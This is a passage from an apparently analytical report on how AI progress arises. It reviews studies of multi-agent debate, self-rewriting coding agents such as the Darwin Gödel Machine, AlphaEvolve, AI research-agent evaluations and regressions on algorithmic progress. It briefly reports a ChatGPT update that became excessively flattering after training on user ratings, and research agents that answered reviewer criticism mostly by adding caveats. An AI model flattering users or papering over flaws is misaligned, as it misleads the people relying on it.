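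Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, examined nine studies for this problem. In 123 comparisons, a team had beaten a single model that answered only once. The team's advantage vanished or reversed in 53 of them when the single model could answer several times. It remained in the other 70, though some of the single models may still have had smaller budgets than the teams.

One of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues (2025), shows that discussion can lower accuracy. Across 14 combinations of model and test, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a simple vote among five answers 74.7%. The vote used the answers the agents gave before debating, so the debate took more computation and made the results less accurate.

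A simple model explains when this happens. Suppose that in each round a share a of the wrong agents switch to the right answer, while a share b of the right ones switch to a wrong answer. If a fraction p are right at the start of the round,

change in p = a(1 − p) − bp

Accuracy then moves toward a/(a + b). With a = 30% and b = 10%, that is 75%, so discussion raises the accuracy of a group that starts at 50% and lowers that of a group that starts at 90%. The fixed rates are a simplification, because real agents are more likely to switch when many others disagree with them.

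Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and five kinds of team the same number of tokens for thinking about questions that required combining several facts. The single agent was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest. With 500 tokens, it averaged 39.0% and the best type of team 38.0%. With the smallest budget of 100 tokens, which was too few for much reasoning, the best type of team led by 37.0% to 29.0%.

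Information theory gives a reason to expect this. If one agent has all the evidence, a message based on that evidence cannot contain more information about the answer than the evidence does. But a model may use a long document badly, and a team that divides or filters the material could then do better. Tran and Kiela tested models from 2025 on questions with short answers, which are very different from a research project lasting weeks.

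Agents have more to gain from talking when each knows something the others do not. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which four agents choose between two options, with the decisive facts scattered among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of other Claude models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Most of the models tended to settle on whatever the shared facts suggested and ignore evidence that only one member had. Because the models differed so much, negative results from weaker ones may not hold for stronger ones.

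Anthropic also compared independent and coordinated agents at finding security flaws in 15 software projects. Agents working independently found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. A group of 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 using 27 million tokens, which is about three times as many flaws per token. But roughly half of the group's flaws were in parts of the code where the independent agents had not been told to look. Within the main code, the two methods found similar numbers of flaws per token. Both methods found 12 of the same flaws, so the independent agents found nine that the group missed.

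Agents can divide up a search for flaws more easily than they can build software together. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to create a game in 12 hours. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed hundreds of changes but merged few of them into the shared program. The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mostly by working in separate files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked extensively on shared files and still merged most of their changes, and even their games were poor. Copies of a model can also make similar choices. In an early trial, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of the code.

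The largest case is the Navier–Stokes effort, in which 10,000 agents used about 130 billion output tokens, or roughly 13 million each. OpenAI reports that a group of nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The company then gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes and encouraged different groups to try different approaches before it pooled their insights. One result thus became the starting point for a harder one, as accumulation requires. Keeping the groups apart for a while also resembles the spaced copying that worked best for GLM.

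The proof shows that a very large group of agents can solve a problem that had been open for decades, but it is unclear how much of the success came from communication, how much from the model and how much from the number of attempts. OpenAI does not report what the same number of tokens would have achieved without communication. It also switched to a more fully trained version of its model during the effort, and people decided where to move agents and when to combine their work.

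### From a few agents to a whole field

All of these experiments are small compared with AI research, where thousands of people and many more agents have built on one another's work for years. Their length may matter more than their size. In the bandit experiment, a single agent following the hand-designed rule had nearly found the best option by the end, so copying could do little except save time. Cumulative culture should matter most on tasks that are too hard for one agent to solve alone, but few of the tasks were that hard apart from Navier–Stokes, which had no control group.

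Even the "solo" learners drew on other people's knowledge, because language models have already learned from human writing. An experiment that stops them from reading one another's notes tests only the value of a little more exchange. The results therefore do not show how much a laboratory would lose by cutting itself off from the field.

Real developers also differ from one another more than most of these agents do. Jha and colleagues used one model in each population and drew every agent's tasks from the same source. Companies have different data, chips, customers and staff, so they are more likely to know things their rivals don't. In Zhuang's experiment, a mixed group of models improved faster than more uniform groups, which suggests that experiments with identical agents may underestimate the value of sharing.

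Companies also have separate budgets. Comparing populations at equal total cost is the right test of whether sharing makes a whole population progress faster, but a company deciding whether to copy a rival considers only its own spending. The GPT-OSS populations reached about the same accuracy with a third fewer tokens. A company copying a rival would want that saving whether or not it helped the field as a whole.

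A more revealing experiment would run for months on problems that no single agent could finish, using several different models. It would compare groups that share what they learn with groups that don't, on equal budgets, mainly to see whether the sharing groups' advantage keeps growing.

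## Experiments in which one AI system improves itself

According to the single-system account, one AI system should be able to improve itself, keep the gains and build on them with little outside help. Researchers have tested this on a small scale by letting AI agents rewrite their own code. The agents became much better at programming, but there is little evidence that they became better at improving themselves.

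### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses tests instead. The system is a programming agent made up of a language model and a harness, the surrounding code that gives the model its tools and instructions. The agent can rewrite its harness, but the model's parameters never change.

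In each round, a fixed program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. A language model reads the logs of the parent's work on test problems and suggests one general improvement. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make the change, and the new agent attempts a set of programming problems. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

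After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real faults in open-source software, up from 20% at the start. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

The improvements were ordinary engineering. For example, the first agent could only view or replace whole files, while later ones could view chosen lines and replace specific text. Later agents also made several attempts at a problem and had a model choose the best. OpenHands, an open-source agent designed by people, scored 51% on the same SWE-bench problems, so the system started with a deliberately simple agent and roughly caught up with human designers.

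Some of the gains carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the first agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench problems and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The harness that evolved on Polyglot carried over less well, raising the same model's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. When a better harness works with other models, a rival that obtains the code gets the improvement without repeating the search.

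### Archives as populations

The Darwin Gödel Machine is one system when seen from outside, but its archive is a population of agents that inherit code, change it and leave more descendants if they do well. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this population structure matters by removing parts of the design. The Polyglot scores below come from a subset of 50 problems, on which the first agent scored 14%.

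| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, the system barely improved on SWE-bench and did not improve at all on Polyglot, because one bad change harmed every version that came after it. A version that kept the archive but always built on the best agent also did worse than the full system. Two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents. A rule that always built on the top scorer would have abandoned that lineage, much as Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups abandoned approaches that would have led to better results later.

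Each version ran for 80 rounds, but the full system cost $22,000 to run on SWE-bench, while the version without an archive and the one in which the first agent made every change cost about $10,000 each. Better agents advanced to longer tests and often cost more to run. Greater spending may therefore explain some of the full system's advantage, but probably not the whole gap between 23% and 50%.

The branches of the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive do not learn from one another. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) changed this by choosing two parent agents at a time and letting them read each other's code changes, logs and failures before producing the next pair. The best agent solved 71.0% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7% for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine with isolated branches. On Polyglot, the scores were 88.3% and 68.3%.

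Both methods produced the same number of agents using the same models, so the comparison is fairer than most in the previous section. It still doesn't isolate the effect of sharing, because the sharing agents had more material to read and the two methods chose parents by different rules. Both methods switched to a stronger language model two-thirds of the way through, so self-improvement does not account for the whole rise from the starting score of 20%. Sharing may have worked better here than in Jha and colleagues' bandit experiment because the program made the agents share, so they did not have to judge when copying was worthwhile.

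### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies a similar loop to programs other than itself. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how the system keeps a population of programs, uses a language model to alter some of the better ones, and scores the results with an evaluator. It can also preserve variety by evolving separate "islands" of programs or by taking features such as program length into account, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026).

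People supply the starting program and the evaluator, which can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions.

One of AlphaEvolve's best-known results is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best. The system has also improved data-center scheduling, chip circuits and the code for large matrix multiplications, as *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) notes. Google DeepMind reported that the new scheduling rule recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The new matrix code ran 23% faster and cut the training time of Gemini, Google's family of language models, by 1%.

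AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models and helped train their successors. AI therefore sped up AI development, but the effect was small. Halving the training time would take about 69 successive savings of 1%, and the result gives no evidence that each saving makes the next one easier to find.

Within about six months, outsiders had released several open-source systems similar to AlphaEvolve. One of them, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Google kept the savings that AlphaEvolve found in its own data centers, but it did not have exclusive use of the technique for long.

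### Whether the improver gets better

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper assumes that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at finding improvements, because rewriting an agent is itself a programming task. The full system raised its SWE-bench score from 20% to 50%. When the first agent made every change, the score still rose to 39%, so at least 19 of the 30 points did not require a better improver. The other 11 might have come from a better improver or from the full system's extra spending.

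Newer designs are meant to strengthen this part of the loop. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), chooses which agent to build on based partly on how well that agent's descendants perform. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets agents rewrite the procedure that generates their own modifications, which the original system could not do.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-day experiment by Weco AI, a company that builds agents for machine-learning and optimization work. Its AIDE² system proposed 99 rewrites of a simple research agent and accepted seven. The agent's score on private test data rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or beat the human-built one on four benchmarks that were not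 used to select the rewrites. Every version had the same budget, so the gains did not come from a larger budget.

However, Weco's human-built agent proposed all of the rewrites, using a more capable language model, so the agent that improved was not improving itself. When Srikanth and colleagues put one of the evolved agents in that role, it also found improvements, but the results were too noisy to show whether it was any better at proposing rewrites. The discoveries also did not speed up during the main run, with accepted rewrites at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85.

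A cleaner test would give an old and a new improver the same starting program and the same budget, then compare what they produce. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, looked for such tests in 114 studies of self-improving systems. Only four of the 26 studies that claimed to have produced a better improver had run such a test. Among the 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving, 60% tested the final system on problems that had not influenced its selection, but only 22% evaluated two or more reruns of the whole process. The field therefore has much better evidence that these loops produce useful agents than that they produce better improvers.

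### Research without a clear score

Each of these systems is given a score to raise, but researchers often have to decide what to measure. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this more open-ended work with "shadow evaluations". They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data in a table have shifted away from the data a model was built to handle.

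The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and separate credits for experiments. The researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computer setups and ran hundreds of experiments with little help. Their first hypotheses even resembled the authors' own, but they soon dropped the ambitious ones after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. An AI reviewer never accepted a draft and raised many of the problems that the human graders later found. The agents mostly responded to the reviewer by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

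Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw similar failures. After some pilot runs, they also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the harness. The model made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none of the changes seemed to address the main problems. The Claude Fable 5 result is weak evidence, because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's ability to do frontier AI research.

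Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. The lead researchers also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. The failures are specific enough that bias probably does not explain them, but they occurred in models from mid-2026, which newer models have already surpassed.

### Why agents can beat experts and still fail

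Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They measured how well models choose experiments on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data. The model being tested described each experiment, and a fixed programming agent carried it out. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and the best attempt on each task set the standard. The main measure was

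compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed ÷ computing time the model needed to reach the same score

If the expert needed 40 hours on a chip and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results has risen more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months.

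The newer model explains only part of the difference from the shadow evaluations. Opus 4.8, which wrote the rejected papers, had a multiplier of 0.84 in TasteVal, not far below the best human attempts. So it chose experiments nearly as well as an expert on one kind of problem but failed badly at another.

TasteVal supplies the problem and a quick, reliable score, so a model can learn from each experiment whether it is getting closer. Researchers must also decide what would count as an answer and when a disappointing result means that the question needs rethinking. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, but a drop is what one would expect.

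The tasks also did not require much originality. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified, and none of the human experts' submissions, contained a component new to the research literature. Most of the better submissions combined known methods. The models also shared a weakness with the shadow agents. The best human experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real.

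Two other studies suggest that models generate ideas better than they choose among them. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models proposed 415 small experiments based on recent papers, and a separate agent tried to run them all. AI judges considered 194 of them sound, valuable and new. The models' top choices were better than random picks, but not clearly better than the first experiments they had written down. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI proposals with human papers, looking at ideas from both that differed from what the field went on to do. They judged the AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed.

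How much this limits self-improvement depends on how much of AI development can be clearly scored. Training speed and prediction error are easy to measure, and Genewein and colleagues attribute much past algorithmic progress to many small changes. A laboratory might therefore gain a lot from models that only tune and combine known methods. But if progress also depends on occasional new ideas such as the transformer, people would still have to come up with them, or models would have to get better at open-ended work.

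### Debate inside a single model

Reasoning models often generate questions about their own approach before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B with that of similar models without reasoning training, on 8,262 problems. The reasoning models more often generated questions and then answered them, and more often switched between points of view, even in texts of similar length.

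To test whether this helps, Kim and colleagues strengthened a pattern in a smaller model's internal activity while it worked on an arithmetic puzzle. The pattern usually appears when someone in a conversation expresses surprise or realization, as with "Oh!". Strengthening it raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8% and made the model check its work and abandon failing attempts more often. Pushing the pattern in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

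In another experiment, small models learned to question themselves during training that rewarded only correct, properly formatted answers. Models first trained on dialogues improved faster during this stage than those first trained on monologues, especially early on.

Evans and colleagues take these results as evidence that reasoning is a social process even within one mind. The intervention shows that one conversational pattern can improve reasoning, at least in a small model on one puzzle. But other conversational patterns, chosen at random, helped only about four percentage points more than unrelated patterns, so most of the gain seems to come from something specific to the surprise pattern, perhaps that it prompts the model to stop and check.

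The model argues with itself in a way that resembles a conversation, but all of its "voices" have the same parameters and the same information. None of them has run an experiment that the others have not seen, so the model is not social in the way that matters most for the distributed account. Internal debate may help explain why Tran and Kiela found that single agents did about as well as teams with the same budget. If one model can already raise and answer objections, a second copy with the same facts has less to add.

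### Learning from deployed copies

The argument from pooled learning requires deployed copies of a model to send what they learn back into shared parameters. Some developers already do a limited version of this. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, reported in 2025 that it was retraining its code-completion model throughout the day on whether users accepted its suggestions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

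In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update whose training included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update made the model excessively flattering, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company thought the ratings had contributed, since people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

An agent can also learn from its work without changes to the model. *Harness^2* (2026) describes a system that works through a stream of tasks, improving its harness as it goes and keeping useful tools and lessons for later tasks. The system isn't given the correct answers and never returns to a finished task.

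These examples fall well short of a model that learns whole occupations from its copies. A click records whether a user liked a suggestion, but very little of what the copy worked out while producing it. Even so, a company's stream of user feedback would be much harder for rivals to copy than a better harness.

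## Statistical estimates of what produced past gains

Researchers can also estimate the sources of past gains by comparing released models. If newer models outperform older ones trained with the same compute, the difference should come from better methods or data. If one developer's models consistently outperform others of the same date and training compute, that developer probably knows something its rivals don't. Two studies from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) suggest that the largest gains came from applying more and more compute to a few published ideas. Only a few companies could afford enough compute to exploit those ideas fully.

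### Four parts of a model's score

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analyzed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each model they had an estimate of its training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 · log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

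Here y is the model's score, corrected for guessing. The period term is the same for all models released at about the same time, so it measures progress shared by the whole field. The developer term measures how much better one company's models do than those of small developers, an advantage Mertens and colleagues call "secret sauce". The remainder covers whatever is particular to one model.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. With a coefficient of 0.789, ten times as much compute multiplies those odds by e^0.789, or about 2.2. A model that scores 50% has even odds, so a tenfold increase in compute should raise its score to about 69%, and another tenfold increase to about 83%.

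The same coefficient converts the other terms into amounts of compute. The period term was 0.692 higher at the end of the data than at the start, so shared progress had the same effect as multiplying a developer's compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5. By the same conversion, Microsoft and Nvidia used compute about 61 times as efficiently as small developers, compared with 2.3 times for DeepSeek.

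Models from a single developer also varied widely in compute efficiency. After adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Some may have been experiments or specialized models, but a company with reliable secret techniques should probably get more consistent results.

Across all 809 models, compute accounts for about 32% of the variation, the developer for 14% and shared progress for about 7%. Nearly half remains unexplained. Compute matters much more at the frontier, where Mertens and colleagues conclude that it explains 80–90% of performance. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, and the best in the last period was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. That is a rise of 2.5 in the log-odds of the score. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold and contributed 2.9, more than the whole rise.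 Shared progress added 0.7 and the difference between the two developers added 0.3, but GPT-4.5 was unusually inefficient for an OpenAI model, which subtracted 1.3.

Methods mattered more for small models. The compute a major developer needed to score 15% fell 50-fold over the period, and shared and developer-specific improvements contributed about equally.

### How firm the frontier result is

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 calculations. That is 40 times the level that the largest training runs probably passed in 2025, so it may be much too high. If the true figure were a tenth as large, compute would have contributed 2.1 instead of 2.9, still most of the rise.

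They also repeated the analysis without such estimates. In that version, the best late model was DeepSeek V3, and compute contributed 1.5 to its lead over Llama 2, compared with 0.7 from shared progress. But their compute figure for DeepSeek V3 appears to count all 671 billion parameters, and the model uses only 37 billion for each token. Counting only the parameters in use would cut the compute figure 18-fold and reduce compute's contribution to about 0.5, less than shared progress contributed.

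The coefficients also depend on which models are included. For the 61 larger models from major developers, the compute coefficient is only 0.467 and the period term is 0.799, which makes shared progress worth about 50-fold. With these values, compute contributed 1.7 to the gap between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, while shared and developer-specific methods together contributed 1.5. For all 122 models from major developers, shared progress was worth only about twofold. Compute is still the largest single factor in most versions, but the 80–90% estimate is probably too high and certainly too precise.

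The developer terms are even harder to interpret because they include the benefit of learning from larger "teacher" models. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the model at the end of the 50-fold comparison, by cutting down one of its larger models and then training the result by distillation. Minitron's compute figure excludes the larger model's training. Microsoft trained its efficient Phi models partly on text generated by larger models, including some of OpenAI's. Distillation can save a great deal of compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute. Some of the measured "secret sauce" therefore came from other developers' models, and some of it reflects uncounted compute used to train the larger models.

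The companies with the most capable models did not have the clearest advantages either. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI appear to have used compute about 9 to 13 times as efficiently as small developers, but these estimates are so uncertain that the true advantage could be zero. The study is good evidence that some companies are better at making small models, but much weaker evidence that secret methods kept the leaders ahead.

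### The 22,000-fold estimate

Earlier work had suggested large gains from better methods. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation that predicts a model's error from its size, training data and date. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

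At that rate, methods would have produced a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023, while the compute developers used grew about a millionfold. Ho and colleagues warned against relying on the 22,000 figure, because their data contained no direct example of a gain even half as large. They attributed 60–95% of the improvement in performance to compute.

Ho and colleagues' equation assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that laboratories choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work. If those with better methods use less data, the equation will underestimate the value of data and attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time. Ho and colleagues' coefficient for data was about 0.04, whereas controlled experiments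 give about 0.37. They divide by this coefficient to calculate the rate of progress, so their estimate of the rate could be about nine times too high.

Whitfill presents this as a rough first calculation. The bias would be in the opposite direction if the laboratories with the best methods also used the most data. The same problem affects Mertens and colleagues' regression, because a company with better methods may raise money for chips more easily.

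### A few changes account for most of the gain

Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides which methods and how much compute each model gets. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, later revised), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues replaced one component of a small modern transformer at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. For some changes, they relied on calculations or other studies.

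| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Newer schedule for the size of training steps | Less than 1.05 | Small experiments |
| Newer activation function (SwiGLU) | 1.17 | Small experiments |
| Newer way of marking word positions (rotary encoding) | 1.44 | Small experiments |
| Newer rule for adjusting parameters (AdamW) | 1.67 | Small experiments |
| Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 | Small experiments |
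| Using only part of the network for each token (mixture of experts) | About 2 | Other studies |
| Better balance of data and model size | 3.7 at 2023 compute | Calculation |
| Transformer instead of the older LSTM design | 352 at 2023 compute | Extrapolation from small experiments |

The separate gains from the experiments, including the switch from the LSTM (long short-term memory network) to an early transformer, multiply to a predicted total of 21.7-fold. But Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of only 7.9-fold when they compared the modern transformer directly with the LSTM. Four of the changes made since 2017 produced a combined gain of only 1.33-fold, although their separate gains multiply to 3.55-fold.

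They suggest that the parts of a model are adapted to one another. In their analogy, a modern car fitted with a Ford Model T engine might run worse than the original Model T, because the engine doesn't suit the other parts. Likewise, putting one old component into a modern model measures both how bad the component is and how badly it fits. Multiplying the results of several such swaps counts the poor fit repeatedly. If this explanation is right, a rival that learned only one of a leader's tricks might gain little until it had adopted the others.

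A total of less than tenfold seems very far from 22,000. Most of the difference comes from changes that are worth more at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and found that the error of each design followed a curve of the form

error = 1.9 + A · C^(−α)

where C is training compute and 1.9 is the error that no model can avoid. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, so the transformer's error falls faster as compute grows. Suppose that an LSTM trained with compute C and a transformer trained with C/G reach the same error. Setting their curves equal makes the gain G proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore nearly doubles the transformer's advantage.

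Balancing data and model size better also produced larger gains as models grew. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that data and model size should grow about equally. This correction produced a 3.7-fold gain at the 2023 scale.

The two changes, together with a 2.6-fold gain from everything else, give a total gain of about 3,360-fold by 2023. Because gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compared them on a logarithmic scale, where the two changes account for 88% of the total. Ho and colleagues had estimated the transformer's gain at only about sevenfold, using an equation in which that gain hardly depended on compute.

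The total is very uncertain. The LSTM experiments reached about 10^17 calculations, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves about 100,000-fold. If the gap between the two exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, the total could range from 485 to 35,860. Across that range, the two changes would still account for most of the total.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. A series of ever-larger transformers with mixture of experts gets about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but shows no annual improvement over ordinary transformers, because mixture of experts gives the same twofold gain at every size. Measured algorithmic progress can therefore stay rapid for years after the last new idea. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites studies that found larger gains from mixture of experts that also grow with compute.

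### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues did not test better training data, which may have mattered more than most changes to the models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text datasets from the same years. At 10^19 calculations of training compute, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a 12-fold gain, while the corresponding change in model design gave a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were largely independent, so a developer could benefit from better data without changing its model design.

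Every design and collection in this experiment was public, so any developer could have had the gains it measured. It provides little evidence about the private data that leading laboratories buy or generate. The models were also tiny by current standards. Patel and Han think that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text too, and Forethought cites a study in which filtering became harmful with enough compute.

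### Compute as a third explanation

The transformer and the better balance of data and model size were both published, as the distributed account would predict. But reading a paper doesn't give a developer the chips to use its method at full scale. According to Gundlach and colleagues' curves, a company with 1,000 times a university's compute gains about seven times as much from adopting the transformer. Shared knowledge can therefore widen the gap between large and small developers.

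A lead from compute can look much like one from self-improvement. In both cases, one company may stay ahead for years, and its advantage may grow if better models bring in money for more chips. The difference is that a rival could close a compute gap by buying or renting enough chips, without discovering any of the leader's secrets. The fact that few companies are at the frontier is therefore not enough to support the single-system account.

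The effects of methods and compute are hard to separate completely. Patel and Han argue that changes to model design were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible. Without those changes, training might have become unstable or run out of memory. Someone who only compares compute with scores would attribute the whole gain to the chips, even though the chips would have been of little use without the new methods.

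Compute also affects who finds the next improvement. If an idea saves only a little compute in small experiments but a lot in large ones, researchers without many chips may overlook it. Forethought argues that more compute makes such ideas easier to notice, since even a badly built transformer would now easily beat an LSTM. This suggests that the largest laboratories may produce a growing share of important advances, even if the ideas spread quickly.

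The same argument weakens the case for a software explosion on a fixed stock of chips, because past efficiency gains came partly from growing compute. Using figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' study, Forethought calculates that methods improved efficiency about 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, but would have improved it only 155-fold with compute held at 10^18 calculations. Forethought also notes that today's larger scale may let researchers find useful methods they couldn't have found before, so slow progress at small scales doesn't prove that progress would be slow now.

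Better methods also help followers, because they reduce the compute needed to match what a leader has already done. How fast that requirement falls is very uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates with halving times of six to eight months, but they measure different things. Ho and colleagues' estimate is for training a model to predict text, while the one from *The Price of Progress* (2025) is for the cost of running open-weight models. The third is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

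*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale and finds somewhat faster progress than earlier work. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes training after pretraining, is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with a range of twofold to fiftyfold. At the tenfold rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could reach the leader's current level in about a year.

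MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher range of 16× to 60× per year. A commenter on LessWrong objected that this result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability, so a later model could easily look efficient by comparison.

### Reasoning models and AI-assisted research

Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, and therefore some of the fastest progress, because they had no data on how much compute such models use while answering. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on its combined capability index had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared two years earlier, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models as a check, compute remained the most important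 factor at the frontier but explained less of the progress there.

Epoch AI also observes that capabilities recently improved for about a year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. It counts the tasks developers create for reinforcement learning as data. A company can keep these tasks secret, which could make proprietary methods more important than they were in the period Mertens and colleagues studied.

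Scale probably matters in reinforcement learning too. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimated how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. Those models are far smaller than commercial ones, so the best share for frontier models could be quite different.

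Methods and compute appear to have contributed more equally when researchers measure progress by the length of the software and research tasks that models can complete. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that better methods account for 46% of the growth in task length, and more compute for the rest. The paper also pools four estimates of how fast efficiency improves, and arrives at about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. Uncertainty about that rate alone accounts for 45% of the paper's uncertainty over whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips or researchers.

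None of these estimates isolates AI's contribution to AI research. If every laboratory used the same AI assistant, the benefit would appear as shared progress in Mertens and colleagues' regression. If one laboratory had a better assistant than the others, the benefit would appear partly in the developer term. But that term is constant over the whole period, so it cannot show whether a company's advantage was growing. To detect a growing lead, researchers would need to estimate each developer's efficiency separately for each period, using accurate compute figures that the leading companies do not publish.

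## Case histories of individual advances

Comparisons like Mertens and colleagues' can show that one company gets more from its compute than another, but not whether that company invented its methods or read about them. Tracing individual advances from one contributor to the next can often show where the methods came from, at least when somebody published them.

### From attention to the transformer

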